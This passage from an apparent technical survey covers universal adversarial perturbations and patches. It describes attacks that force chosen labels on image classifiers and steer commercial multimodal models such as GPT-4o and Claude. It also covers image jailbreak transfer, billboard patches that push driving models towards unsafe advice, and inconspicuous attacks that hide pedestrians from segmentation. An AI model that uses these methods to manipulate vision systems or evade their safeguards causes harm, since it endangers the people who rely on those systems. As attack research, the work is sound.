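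| Method | Training images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | ImageNet | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 80.9% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | not reported |
| GD-UAP | none | 87.0% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
| Class impressions | none | 89.0% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The last method makes its own training images. According to the 2021 survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the attacker starts from noise and adjusts it until the network assigns it to some class with high confidence. The attacker then uses these "class impressions" in place of photographs. Without real images, the attack did 4 to 12 points worse on AlexNet, but as much as 47 points worse on ResNet-152.

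### Recent data-free methods

Data-free attacks have since become stronger. *TRM-UAP* (2023) attacked only the early layers, whose features are more generic, and raised the ratio of positive to negative activations there. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) appears to have the strongest data-free result so far. Lee, Song and Son noticed that a network can classify different parts of one pattern as different things. One network classified a whole pattern as "safe" but pieces of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

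They therefore used the unfinished pattern as a source of training images. In each round, the method adds noise to the pattern, cuts out random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these samples and updates the pattern so that adding it to them excites the network's layers. The method gives more weight to samples whose predictions the pattern has barely changed.

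The resulting patterns had an average fooling ratio of 90.0 percent on the five networks in the table, with 96.3 percent on VGG-16 and 85.7 percent on ResNet-152. A strong method that uses ImageNet images averaged 95.9 percent on the same networks, so working without images now lowers the average by about six points. The data-free patterns often did better on networks they were not made for. The pattern made for ResNet-152 fooled the other four networks on an average of 77.7 percent of images, compared with 69.1 percent for the method that uses ImageNet.

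Comparisons with older methods are less certain. Lee, Song and Son list GD-UAP at 90.0 percent on VGG-16 and 45.9 percent on GoogLeNet, whereas the original paper reported 63.1 and 71.4 percent. Differences this large suggest that some of the reported performance loss of early data-free methods came from the particular network weights or settings.

A second recent method uses the network's weights more directly. A linear layer stretches some input directions more than others. For example, a layer that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) but does not change (0, 1). Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, compute the most-stretched direction for every linear layer and look for a pattern that shifts each layer's input in that layer's direction. Their patterns fooled AlexNet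 on 94.0 percent of images and VGG-16 on 93.4 percent, but GoogLeNet on only 60.4 percent.

This method can work with access to only part of the network. Using the first half of AlexNet's layers, it reached a fooling ratio of 90.0 percent. Yan and Tian highlight a loss of only 4 percent when half the layers are available. That figure fits AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not VGG-16, where the ratio fell from 93.4 to 67.1 percent.

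All of these attacks are untargeted. A loss that rewards activity in every layer does not let the attacker choose a particular label.

### The logit correlation test

Zhang, Benz and colleagues approached the problem by asking how much a photograph and a perturbation each contribute to the network's output. Earlier analyses had looked at the perturbed image as a whole. They instead fed the network three inputs in turn: a photograph a, a perturbation b, and their sum c. They recorded the full list of logits each time, one for each of the 1,000 classes, and compared the lists using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

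correlation(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The numerator is the covariance of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that one list is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, and a value of 0 means that they have no linear relation. An invented example with four classes shows how this works:

| Class | Photograph alone | Perturbation alone | Sum |
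|---|---|---|---|
| lorikeet | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| teapot | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| sea lion | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| truck | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the first and third columns is 0.09, and between the second and third it is 0.997. The perturbation determines nearly the whole output, including the ranking of the classes that were not predicted.

To check that the measure is meaningful, the researchers took 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs, added the two photographs in each pair, and ran VGG-19 on the sums. The network gave 445 of the sums the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96 percent of these cases it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation. It gave the other 555 sums a third label, and in those cases the two correlations were closer together.

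They then applied the test to perturbations. Their supplement gives these results for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, on VGG-19:

| Added to the photograph | Network's answer | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the added input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | lorikeet | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Random noise | lorikeet | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | Yorkshire terrier | 0.14 | 0.84 |
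| Universal perturbation for "sea lion" | sea lion | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Untargeted per-image perturbation | macaw | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Per-image perturbation for "sea lion" | sea lion | 0.62 | 0.25 |

With random noise, the photograph determines the output and the noise contributes little. With the targeted universal perturbation, the roles are reversed. The output closely follows the network's response to the perturbation alone, and the photograph has about as little influence as noise normally does. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that a targeted universal perturbation is itself a feature of the target class, one that the network recognises whatever the background. (Their 2021 explanation of dominant labels extends this idea to untargeted perturbations.)

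The per-image perturbation for "sea lion", by contrast, has little of the effect by itself that it has on the photograph. It works only in combination with the lorikeet, whose own features remain largely present in the output. This helps explain why a perturbation made for one image usually has little effect on another.

There is less evidence for this contrast than for the measure itself. The supplement shows three photographs, each on a different network. On AlexNet, a per-image perturbation that changed the label from "water tower" to "fig" had a correlation of 0.37 with the output, not far below the photograph's 0.42. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the universal perturbation made VGG-19 predict "sea lion" with almost full confidence, while the per-image one did so with only 8.4 percent confidence. A per-image attack that continued until the network's confidence was almost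 full might have left a clearer trace of the target class.

The test also suggests why universal perturbations fail on some images. One photograph of a pineapple kept its label on VGG-19 under the "sea lion" perturbation. The output's correlation was 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation. When the researchers added a photograph of a jeep to the pineapple photograph, the network still classified the result as "pineapple" with near certainty. The pineapple's features were evidently strong enough to dominate other inputs in general. This is only one image, but it fits the later finding that different universal perturbations tend to fail on the same photographs.

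### The clamped loss and the algorithm

If the photographs act as noise, the attacker does not need the network's training images. Any varied collection of photographs should provide suitable backgrounds, and the attacker can look for a pattern that the network classifies as the target on all of them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used this loss for each image:

L = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + v) − Zₜ(x + v), −κ )

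Zᵢ is the logit of class i, t is the target label, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among all the other classes. The loss falls as the target's logit rises relative to that maximum, but it stops falling once the lead reaches κ, which the researchers set to 10. Suppose that on three photographs the target leads by 25, leads by 4 and trails by 3. The losses are −10, −4 and 3. The first photograph no longer affects the search, so the pattern changes only to improve the other two. Without this limit, the algorithm could keep increasing the lead on easy photographs instead of improving the results on harder ones.

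The loss can fall because the target's logit rises or the rival's logit drops. The researchers preferred a version that ignores the rival's logit when computing the gradient and uses it only to measure the target's lead. They reasoned that lowering other classes' logits would divert the search from building a strong feature of the target class.

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and repeats four steps 1,000 times:

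1. Draw 32 photographs at random.
2. Add the current pattern to each one and compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern.
3. Update the pattern using Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.
4. Rescale the pattern to the L-infinity budget of 10.

The researchers compared this loss with three others, using "sea lion" as the target and COCO photographs of everyday scenes. On VGG-16 it had the highest targeted fooling ratio, at 82.8 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for the ordinary classification loss. But the results give only mixed support to the argument for ignoring the rival's logit. The version of the clamped loss that also lowers the rival's logit did better on three of the five networks, including AlexNet, where it reached 57.6 percent against 49.4 percent. Although the attack is designed for targeted fooling, the preferred version was more consistently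 ahead on untargeted fooling.

### Results with photographs from other collections

To test whether the source of the photographs matters, Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed patterns for eight target labels, among them "sea lion", "barometer", "fig" and "rock python". They repeated this with ImageNet's own training images and with three sets of proxy images. COCO and VOC are collections for training object detectors, and Places365 contains scenes. These are the average targeted fooling ratios on ImageNet's validation images:

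| Source of photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Using proxy images lowers the 2020 method's scores by at most about seven points, and often by less than one. The 2017 algorithm's fooling ratio on GoogLeNet fell from 78.9 percent with ImageNet to 28.2 percent with proxy images, according to figures that Zhang, Benz and colleagues quote from earlier work. That algorithm pushes each image across its nearest boundary, so the result depends on where those images lie. The 2020 method builds a feature of the target class and needs the images only to make that feature robust to different backgrounds.

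The choice of target label made more difference than the source of the images. With COCO images, the attack on AlexNet succeeded on 71.6 percent of images for "fig" but 29.0 percent for "hand-held computer". For "sea lion", the success rates were 49.4 percent on AlexNet, 58.4 on GoogLeNet, 82.8 on VGG-16, 72.3 on VGG-19 and 70.6 on ResNet-152. Proxy images did much worse than ImageNet images in a few cases that the averages don't show. For "fig" on VGG-19, the success rate was 74.4 percent with ImageNet images and 24.3 with Places365.

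The description of images as noise has limits, because Gaussian noise did not work as a replacement for the photographs used in the search. The resulting pattern had a targeted fooling ratio of 0.0 percent on VGG-19, and the network classified the pattern alone as a zebra, perhaps because of its stripes. When the researchers used plain white images instead, the network classified the resulting pattern alone as a sea lion, the target class, but the targeted fooling ratio was only 0.1 percent when they added the pattern to photographs. The search had found a feature of the target class that the network did not recognize against a background.

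The number of images also matters. With 1,000 images, ImageNet and Places365 gave almost the same ratios on VGG-16, at 81.6 and 81.7 percent. With 100 images, the ratios were 78.7 and 53.1 percent, and with ten they were 66.0 and 0.7 percent. Ten images from ImageNet, the training data, therefore carry useful information that ten Places365 scenes do not, but a large, varied collection of scenes makes up for the difference.

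*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a targeted perturbation that protects pictures from unwanted editing by image generators. The method can compute the perturbation without a collection of photographs, using one target image and backgrounds made of noise or artificial jigsaw patterns.

The closest competitor in 2020 was a generator network that produces targeted patterns and must be trained on ImageNet images. It had reached 52 percent on Inception-V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues reached 53.4 percent with COCO images. The 1.4-point gap is too small to show that their method is stronger, but an attacker can match the earlier result without ImageNet images. In a comparison on three targets, their COCO patterns were ahead by 0.6 to 7.1 points, while Places365 patterns were slightly behind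 on all three.

The targeted patterns also do well on the untargeted measure. Averaged over the eight targets, the COCO patterns changed the label of 92.2 percent of images on VGG-16 and 79.9 percent on ResNet-152, far more than the data-free methods of the time did. Zhang, Benz and colleagues list their method as data-free, although it uses real photographs throughout the search.

### The adversarial patch

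Brown, Mané and colleagues had already forced a chosen label on many scenes in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by limiting the area of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. A universal perturbation with an L-infinity bound of 10 changes every pixel slightly, while a patch replaces one region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. On a 224-by-224 image, a patch that covers a tenth of the area is about 71 pixels across, and its pixels can take any value. People can easily see the patch, but they may take it for a sticker or a piece of art.

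The attacker chooses the patch p to solve:

maximise E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, s)) ]

P is the probability that the network gives to the target label t. The operator A applies a transformation s, such as rotation or rescaling, to the patch and pastes the result into the image x at location l. The expectation E is an average over random images, locations and transformations. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, as in the attacks on whole images, and averaging over locations and transformations lets the attacker place it almost anywhere.

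Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet networks together, with "toaster" as the target label. When they placed a printed copy on a table next to a banana, VGG-16's classification changed from "banana" with 97 percent confidence to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. In tests on 400 images per patch size, the patches were far more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

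Their explanation anticipates the correlation test. A photograph in ImageNet may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to respond to the most prominent object. A patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. They therefore expected a network that labels each object separately to label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

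Other researchers combined the patch with exciting a network's layers without training images. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), their method produced an untargeted patch, then converted it into a targeted one. The targeted patch did no better than the original patch on the networks it was made for.

### Failure on other networks

A universal perturbation made for one network rarely forces the chosen label on another. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested their "sea lion" patterns, computed with COCO images, on all five networks. Each cell gives the targeted fooling ratio, followed by the untargeted one in brackets:

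| Pattern made for | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.61% (90.5%) | 0.01% (54.8%) | 0.13% (60.4%) | 0.09% (58.7%) | 0.02% (47.0%) |
| GoogLeNet | 0.02% (53.3%) | 62.06% (75.5%) | 0.17% (50.5%) | 0.14% (48.8%) | 0.34% (34.9%) |
| VGG-16 | 0.03% (53.7%) | 0.02% (41.3%) | 82.90% (93.6%) | 13.69% (83.0%) | 0.01% (36.7%) |
| VGG-19 | 0.02% (53.7%) | 0.02% (39.8%) | 44.53% (83.4%) | 75.61% (92.5%) | 0.01% (35.4%) |
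| ResNet-152 | 0.03% (54.5%) | 0.07% (42.4%) | 1.63% (55.1%) | 1.05% (55.1%) | 70.20% (80.5%) |

Patterns transfer fairly well between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design. Between networks of different families, the targeted fooling ratio never exceeds 1.63 percent, and it is below 0.1 percent for 12 of the 18 pairs. About 0.1 percent of the validation images show sea lions, so in those 12 cases the pattern leaves fewer images labelled "sea lion" than one would expect with no attack. The same patterns still change between 35 and 60 percent of labels.

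The gap makes sense if each network recognises sea lions by partly different features. A pattern made for one network can disrupt a second network's response to the photograph without containing anything the second network associates with sea lions. On close inspection, people can see shapes like sea lions in the patterns, but other networks apparently don't respond to them.

Patches transferred better. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four networks and found that it could force the target label on a fifth, though it had to be larger than a patch made with access to that network. It had some effect on a commercial image recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The patch had an advantage over the "sea lion" patterns because it could change pixels by any amount and was trained to work on several networks. The failure in the table is therefore not a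 general limit on forced labels, and *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports much higher success on unseen networks, with large differences between target classes.

### One answer for every input

Even on the network it was made for, the perturbation gives every successfully attacked image the same label. With a targeted fooling ratio of 83 percent, VGG-16 would label about 83 of every 100 unrelated photographs "sea lion", and anyone who looked at the results would soon notice the repetition.

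The attack also fails when the attacker needs different wrong answers for different inputs. A single pattern cannot make a shop's checkout camera record steak as potatoes and wine as lemonade, because the camera would record the wine as potatoes too. Once the pattern is added, what the picture shows can hardly affect the answer. When the researchers added the "sea lion" pattern to the lorikeet photograph, the photograph's own logits had a correlation of only 0.06 with the output.

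## Forcing a chosen answer on models the attacker cannot inspect

The "sea lion" patterns of 2020 forced their label on at most 1.63 percent of images when the attacked network came from a different family, although they still changed a third or more of its labels. Later attacks have partly overcome this failure. In 2026, researchers who could not inspect GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial multimodal model, computed single patterns that steered its descriptions of 62 percent of new photographs towards a picture of their choice. But they used a larger budget than in 2020 and accepted a looser match with the target. The same patterns succeeded on only 16 percent of photographs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

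### Why a chosen answer is harder to transfer

An untargeted perturbation only has to disturb the second network, but a targeted one must raise the same class to the top on both. In this invented example, an attacker has computed a "sea lion" pattern on network A and tries it on network B:

| Logit | A, clean | A, with pattern | B, clean | B, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lorikeet | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
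| teapot | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| sea lion | 3 | 14 | 3 | 4 |

The pattern changes the label on both networks, but on B the new label is "teapot".

If two networks behave linearly, the share of a targeted pattern's effect that transfers between them depends on the angle between their gradients for the target class. Suppose the gradient of the "sea lion" logit is w_A in network A and w_B in network B, both of length 1 and separated by an angle θ. The best pattern for A under an L2 budget of c is c·w_A, which raises the logit by c on A and by c·cos θ on B. If cos θ is 0.05, a pattern that adds 20 on A adds only 1 on B. An untargeted attack can still succeed on B if the pattern raises the logit of any of the 999 other classes enough, or lowers that of the original class enough, to change the prediction.

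Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, also say the task is difficult because the gradients that lead from an image to a target class usually point in different directions in different networks.

### Perturbations that transfer better when they are more universal

Wei and colleagues also found that targeted perturbations made for one image transfer better to other models if they also work on other images. They computed targeted perturbations for 1,000 images on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, using two methods. The first repeated basic gradient-sign steps. The second also resized and padded the image at random before each step, smoothed the gradient and added momentum. They then added each perturbation to all the other images and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. The second method, already known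 to transfer better, gave the higher count for every perturbation.

The feature-similarity test used cosine similarity to compare the network's intermediate features across images that a given perturbation had pushed into the target class. The perturbation made the features of different images more alike, and the second method had the larger effect. This agrees with the 2020 logit correlation test, in which the features of a universal perturbation dominated those of the photograph.

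Comparing two methods gives only weak evidence for a general link, since random resizing could improve universality and transfer separately. Wei and colleagues provided stronger evidence when they improved transfer by deliberately making a perturbation more universal. At each step, their attack cuts out a random tenth of the image, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation to the crop and to the whole image. It pushes both towards the target and encourages their intermediate features to be similar. They call the resulting property self-universality because the attack needs no other images.

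With an L-infinity budget of 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, self-universality raised targeted success from 44.3 to 54.2 percent on DenseNet-121, from 29.4 to 45.4 on VGG-16 and from 4.1 to 10.1 on Inception-v3. The gains were smaller when the ordinary classification loss was replaced with one that directly raises the target's logit. That loss already reached 71.8 percent on DenseNet-121 without self-universality, which added 3.7 points. Averaged over four surrogates, the crops alone raised success only from 9.8 to 10.9 percent, and adding the reward for similar features raised it to 15.6.

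A perturbation can work across images and still fail to transfer to other networks, though. The "sea lion" patterns were universal on their own networks but failed on most others, even though Wei and colleagues argue that targeted universal perturbations should transfer between networks trained on the same data because those networks share the features of the target class. Transfer also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and the ordinary loss, even the self-universal perturbations never exceeded a 3.2 percent success rate on the other three networks.

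### Image-text encoders as surrogates

All the networks in that experiment were trained on ImageNet photographs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* instead uses CLIP, a public model trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, as its surrogate. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors. Its training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together. CLIP can therefore classify a picture using any list of labels, by choosing the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's.

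The attack, UnivIntruder, requires the attacked model's list of labels and a public collection of photographs. For a photograph x with label y, a pattern v and a target label t, it computes two differences:

D_x = E_I(x + v) − E_I(x)

D_t = E_T(t) − E_T(y)

E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders. The method adjusts v so that D_x points more closely along D_t than along the corresponding direction for any other label. Using differences reduces the influence of the particular photographs. For example, a bluish tint shared by all of them affects both terms of D_x and largely cancels out. The method randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the perturbed photographs so that v cannot depend on exact pixel positions.

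With "hen" as the target and an L-infinity budget of 32/255, one pattern made without access to the classifiers under attack had an average targeted fooling ratio of 69.7 percent across seven families of ImageNet classifiers. At 16/255 the average fell to 30.4 percent, ranging from 12.7 percent on Swin transformers to 49.4 percent on MobileNet. "Hen" had the highest average of the five labels tested, and "Labrador retriever" reached only 23.0 percent even at the larger budget. The patterns were mostly perceptible at 32/255, while at 16/255 ten volunteers saw no perturbation in 64.5 percent of the images.

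The researchers also tried "hen" patterns on commercial multimodal models, using 100 photographs and a budget of 16/255. They report success rates of 80 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64 percent for GPT-4 and 54 percent for GPT-4o. Any answer that named the hen counted as a success, even if it also named what the photograph showed. Answers that named only the hen made up 52, 34 and 16 percent, respectively. In another 24 percent of answers, GPT-4o mentioned the hen but described it as an unnatural transparent layer, which the researchers counted as detection.

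### One target picture for arbitrary photographs

A model that answers in sentences has no fixed list of labels, so *Make Anything Match Your Target* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture as the target. The attack computes one perturbation for each target picture, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. When the attacker adds this perturbation to any photograph, the model should respond as it would to the target picture.

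As surrogates, the search uses a set of public image encoders of the CLIP type:

minimise Σⱼ Σᵢ L(xⱼ + v, x_target; fᵢ) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Here the xⱼ are a small set of source photographs, the fᵢ are the encoders, and L measures how far apart two pictures are in an encoder's features. The attack makes many photographs resemble one picture to several encoders at once. The attacker hopes that the closed model's encoder will respond the same way.

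Earlier per-image attacks compared one random crop of the photograph with one random crop of the target at each step. This works poorly when the photograph also changes at each step, because a crop of a cat picture may contain only carpet. Lu and colleagues instead use four random crops of the target plus one centred where the encoder's attention is strongest. Averaging m independent crops divides the variance of the gradient by m. Their method also pulls patches of the photograph towards the target more strongly if they already resemble it, and keeps the other patches near their original features. The search starts from a pattern learned from many other targets.

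They tested 100 target pictures. For each, they computed a pattern from 20 photographs and tried it on 30 others. The closed model described both the target picture and the perturbed photograph, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. The table compares their attack with a simpler universal attack, which averages an existing objective over the 20 photographs, and with FOA-Attack, which computes a perturbation for each photograph:

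| Attack | Tested on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | photographs used in the search | 85.5% | 75.5% | 25.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | new photographs | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Simpler universal attack | new photographs | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| FOA-Attack | the photograph it was made for | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| FOA-Attack | new photographs | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

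On the photographs used in the search, the universal pattern scores within ten points of the per-image attack for GPT-4o and Gemini, and higher than it for Claude. New photographs offer a more useful comparison for an attacker. On GPT-4o, reusing a universal pattern on a new photograph scores about 31 points lower than computing a fresh perturbation for it. The gap on Claude is about two points, but only because both attacks do badly there.

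The last row also shows that perturbations made for other photographs score above 0.3 only about 3 percent of the time, so such a score rarely arises by accident. The threshold is still lenient, since the average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27 for new photographs, compared with 0.57 for the per-image attack on its own photographs. Lu and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's descriptions of new photographs for three keywords that annotators had attached to each target picture. At least one keyword appeared in 52.0 percent of the descriptions, and all three appeared in 9.9 percent.

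Using more source photographs makes the pattern succeed much more often on new photographs and somewhat less often on the source photographs. On GPT-4o, with two source photographs, the pattern succeeded on 95 percent of source photographs and 9 percent of new ones. With ten, the rates were 87 and 42.3 percent, and with twenty, 85.5 and 61.7 percent. Success on new photographs was still rising steeply at twenty, so a larger set might narrow the gap further, though the pattern would have to fit more scenes within the same budget.

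In the same test, UnivIntruder succeeded on 17.9 percent of new photographs with GPT-4o, compared with 54 percent in its own evaluation. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its text targets, which discard the details of a particular picture. The tests also differed, since UnivIntruder's own evaluation used the single target "hen" and accepted any answer that named it, while Lu and colleagues compared whole descriptions for 100 targets.

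### What accounts for the improvement since 2020

Between 2020 and 2026, the budget grew from 10 to 16 or 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, image-text encoders replaced ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, and the tests on multimodal models accepted a looser match. No experiment starts from the 2020 method and changes these one at a time, but the comparisons in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* separate them to some extent. These are average targeted fooling ratios on ImageNet classifiers, with "hen" as the target:

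| Attack | Surrogate | Budget 32/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder, one pattern for all images | CLIP | 69.7% | 30.4% |
| CleanSheet, one pattern for all images | several networks trained on the attacked model's data | 52.9% | 10.7% |
| CGNC, a generator that writes a pattern for each image | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 28.5% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 28.2% | 3.8% |
| Self-universality, per image | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 39.7% | 6.7% |

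Halving the budget cuts UnivIntruder's success rate by more than half and CleanSheet's by about four fifths. Both would presumably do even worse at the 2020 budget, which is smaller still. Much of the improvement on classifiers therefore comes from stronger patterns, and none from the looser definition of a target, because these tests still require "hen" to be the top label out of 1,000.

The switch to CLIP does not explain much of it either. CGNC did far worse with CLIP than with an ImageNet network, as did two per-image attacks. With CLIP, the attacker doesn't need the right training data but does need an attack that suits CLIP. Without its random rotations, shifts and coverings, UnivIntruder succeeded only 0.4 to 11.5 percent of the time on four ImageNet networks, even at 32/255. This is close to the 2020 failure, despite a perturbation limit three times as large and a better-informed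 surrogate. The 2020 search used one network and no such transformations, so it did little to discourage patterns that suited only that network, which may explain much of its failure.

The surrogate seems to matter much more for multimodal models. At 16/255, CGNC with its ImageNet surrogate and UnivIntruder perform about equally well on classifiers, at 28.5 and 30.4 percent. On GPT-4o, the same study reports 1 percent for CGNC and 54 percent for UnivIntruder. The methods differ in more than their surrogates, but the gap is probably this large because the image encoders inside multimodal models resemble CLIP more than an ImageNet classifier. The simpler universal attack in the study by Lu and colleagues supports this, reaching 38.0 percent on GPT-4o with public encoders and a plain average over photographs. Better handling of crops and patches raised this to 52.0 percent, and the learned starting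 pattern raised it to 61.7.

For multimodal models, however, the criterion for success matters as much as any technical change. UnivIntruder's success rate on GPT-4o falls from 54 percent to 16 percent if the hen must be the only answer. The failure of 2020 is no longer the general rule. But the closest equivalent of the 2020 test requires an exact label on an unseen classifier at a modest budget, and success rates there are still about 30 percent for an easy target.

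### Shared encoders and driving models

If similar encoders explain transfer, attacks should transfer easily between models that share one. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three models that turn camera images into driving advice. They placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator and optimised them to produce unsafe advice, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. The optimisation used about 6,000 queries to the model for each patch and no gradients.

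At the crosswalk, patches produced the unsafe advice in 71.7 to 84.4 percent of frames on the model they were made for and in 58.3 to 72.1 percent on the other two models. A patch optimised on all three reached 63.5 to 69.8 percent. These rates are far above those for the "sea lion" patterns, but a patch doesn't have to be faint, and the task is easier because the attacker only has to change one of a few driving decisions in a fixed scene. The patches are also universal in a much narrower sense, since they have to work throughout one approach to a crosswalk rather than on arbitrary photographs.

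Fernandez and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer between models because of shared CLIP-based encoders. They base this on attacks appearing to transfer more readily between Dolphins and LeapVAD than between either model and the third, OmniDrive. Their own figures make this doubtful. They define the transfer rate as success on the new model divided by success on the original one. The LeapVAD patch succeeded on 71.7 percent of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1 percent on OmniDrive, which gives a rate of 1.01, but their table lists 0.85. With the corrected rate, the strongest transfer is to OmniDrive, the model whose encoder is supposedly different. Three models are also too few to establish whether shared encoders explain the transfer.

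Other universal attacks on image-text models give the attacker less control over the output or allow fewer targets. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that combines an image pattern with a fixed replacement word in the accompanying text, so that unseen models match pictures with the wrong captions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes universal perturbations on CLIP that transfer across datasets, models and tasks, but according to Lu and colleagues its targeted version covers only ten fixed text descriptions.

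### Exact phrases and forbidden behaviour

Making a photograph look like a hen or a cat to a model requires control over the image encoder's output. An attacker may want more, such as a particular web address in the answer, or a jailbreak, which makes a model comply with requests it is trained to refuse. Attacks with these aims work much less well.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested universal jailbreak images on more than 40 models and found that they rarely transferred. They transferred partially between models that began from identical weights and differed only in later training on image-text data, but not between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. The researchers infer that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes the encoder's output to its language model. This could explain why the encoder attacks do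 better, since they only require different encoders to produce similar outputs for the image, whereas a jailbreak must also have the intended effect on the language model.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured how often universal perturbations change a model's answer and how often they produce the answer the attacker chose. They combined two existing attacks to make universal patterns for seven target phrases, at a budget of 16/255, and compared answers to clean and perturbed images in 6,615 pairs from four open models. The wording differed in 66.4 percent of pairs by an automatic comparison, and a language model judged the change substantial in 46.6 percent. Any trace of the target appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756 percent), and the phrase itself in two. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and pictures of documents, where copying out text was already a plausible response.

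The experiment shows that success rates that count any changed answer can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that universal patterns cannot make a model output a chosen phrase. The second of the two attacks converts the first one's image into a faint pattern, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that this conversion erases part of the message. The number of pairs also suggests that they tested each model only with patterns computed on that model, in which case the low rate would have little to do with transfer. One model, BLIP-2, gave the same answers with and without the patterns in all 2,205 of its pairs, although it had served as a surrogate. Liu and Lao suggest that its lower input resolution may be one cause, but they have not tested this.

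An attacker with full access to a model can use a universal pattern to control at least a short caption by replacing a few patches of a picture. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP, an earlier captioning model, by replacing 7 of the 577 patches into which it divides a picture. Parekh computed each perturbation from 20 photographs and reports that BLIP produced the chosen caption for 94 to 96 percent of images. With three patches, success depended strongly on the word, at 80 percent for "bottle" but 24 percent for "dough". Parekh tested only BLIP, with full access to it, so the results do not show that a chosen caption would transfer to other models.

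## One perturbation that affects only chosen classes

The universal perturbations described so far cause errors on almost every image, so anyone who watches the network's output will soon see that something is wrong. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would prefer a pattern that causes errors only on a few chosen classes. The attacker still adds the same pattern to every image, but its effect now depends on the image's class.

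An early version of this attack worked on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, call an attack inconspicuous if neither the input nor the output would make a person monitoring the system suspicious. Their example is an attacker who hides pedestrians from an emergency braking system. For each training image, they took the network's own segmentation, removed the pedestrians and filled the gaps with the nearest remaining labels. They then searched for one faint pattern that made the network produce these edited segmentations. A weight in the loss balanced the pedestrian pixels against all the others, and the loss ignored any pixel that already had the desired label with more than 75 percent confidence. Later attacks on classifiers also use a weight and a cut-off.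 The finished pattern removed pedestrians from new scenes and left the rest of the segmentation mostly unchanged.

### Patterns for images of a known class

The task is easier if the attacker knows what each image shows and can pick a pattern to suit it. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed such patterns directly from a network's weights, without any images. They removed the network's nonlinear steps, which reduces it to a single matrix with one row uᵢ for each class. The pattern for class j is:

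v = ε · sign( mean of uᵢ over all i ≠ j − uⱼ )

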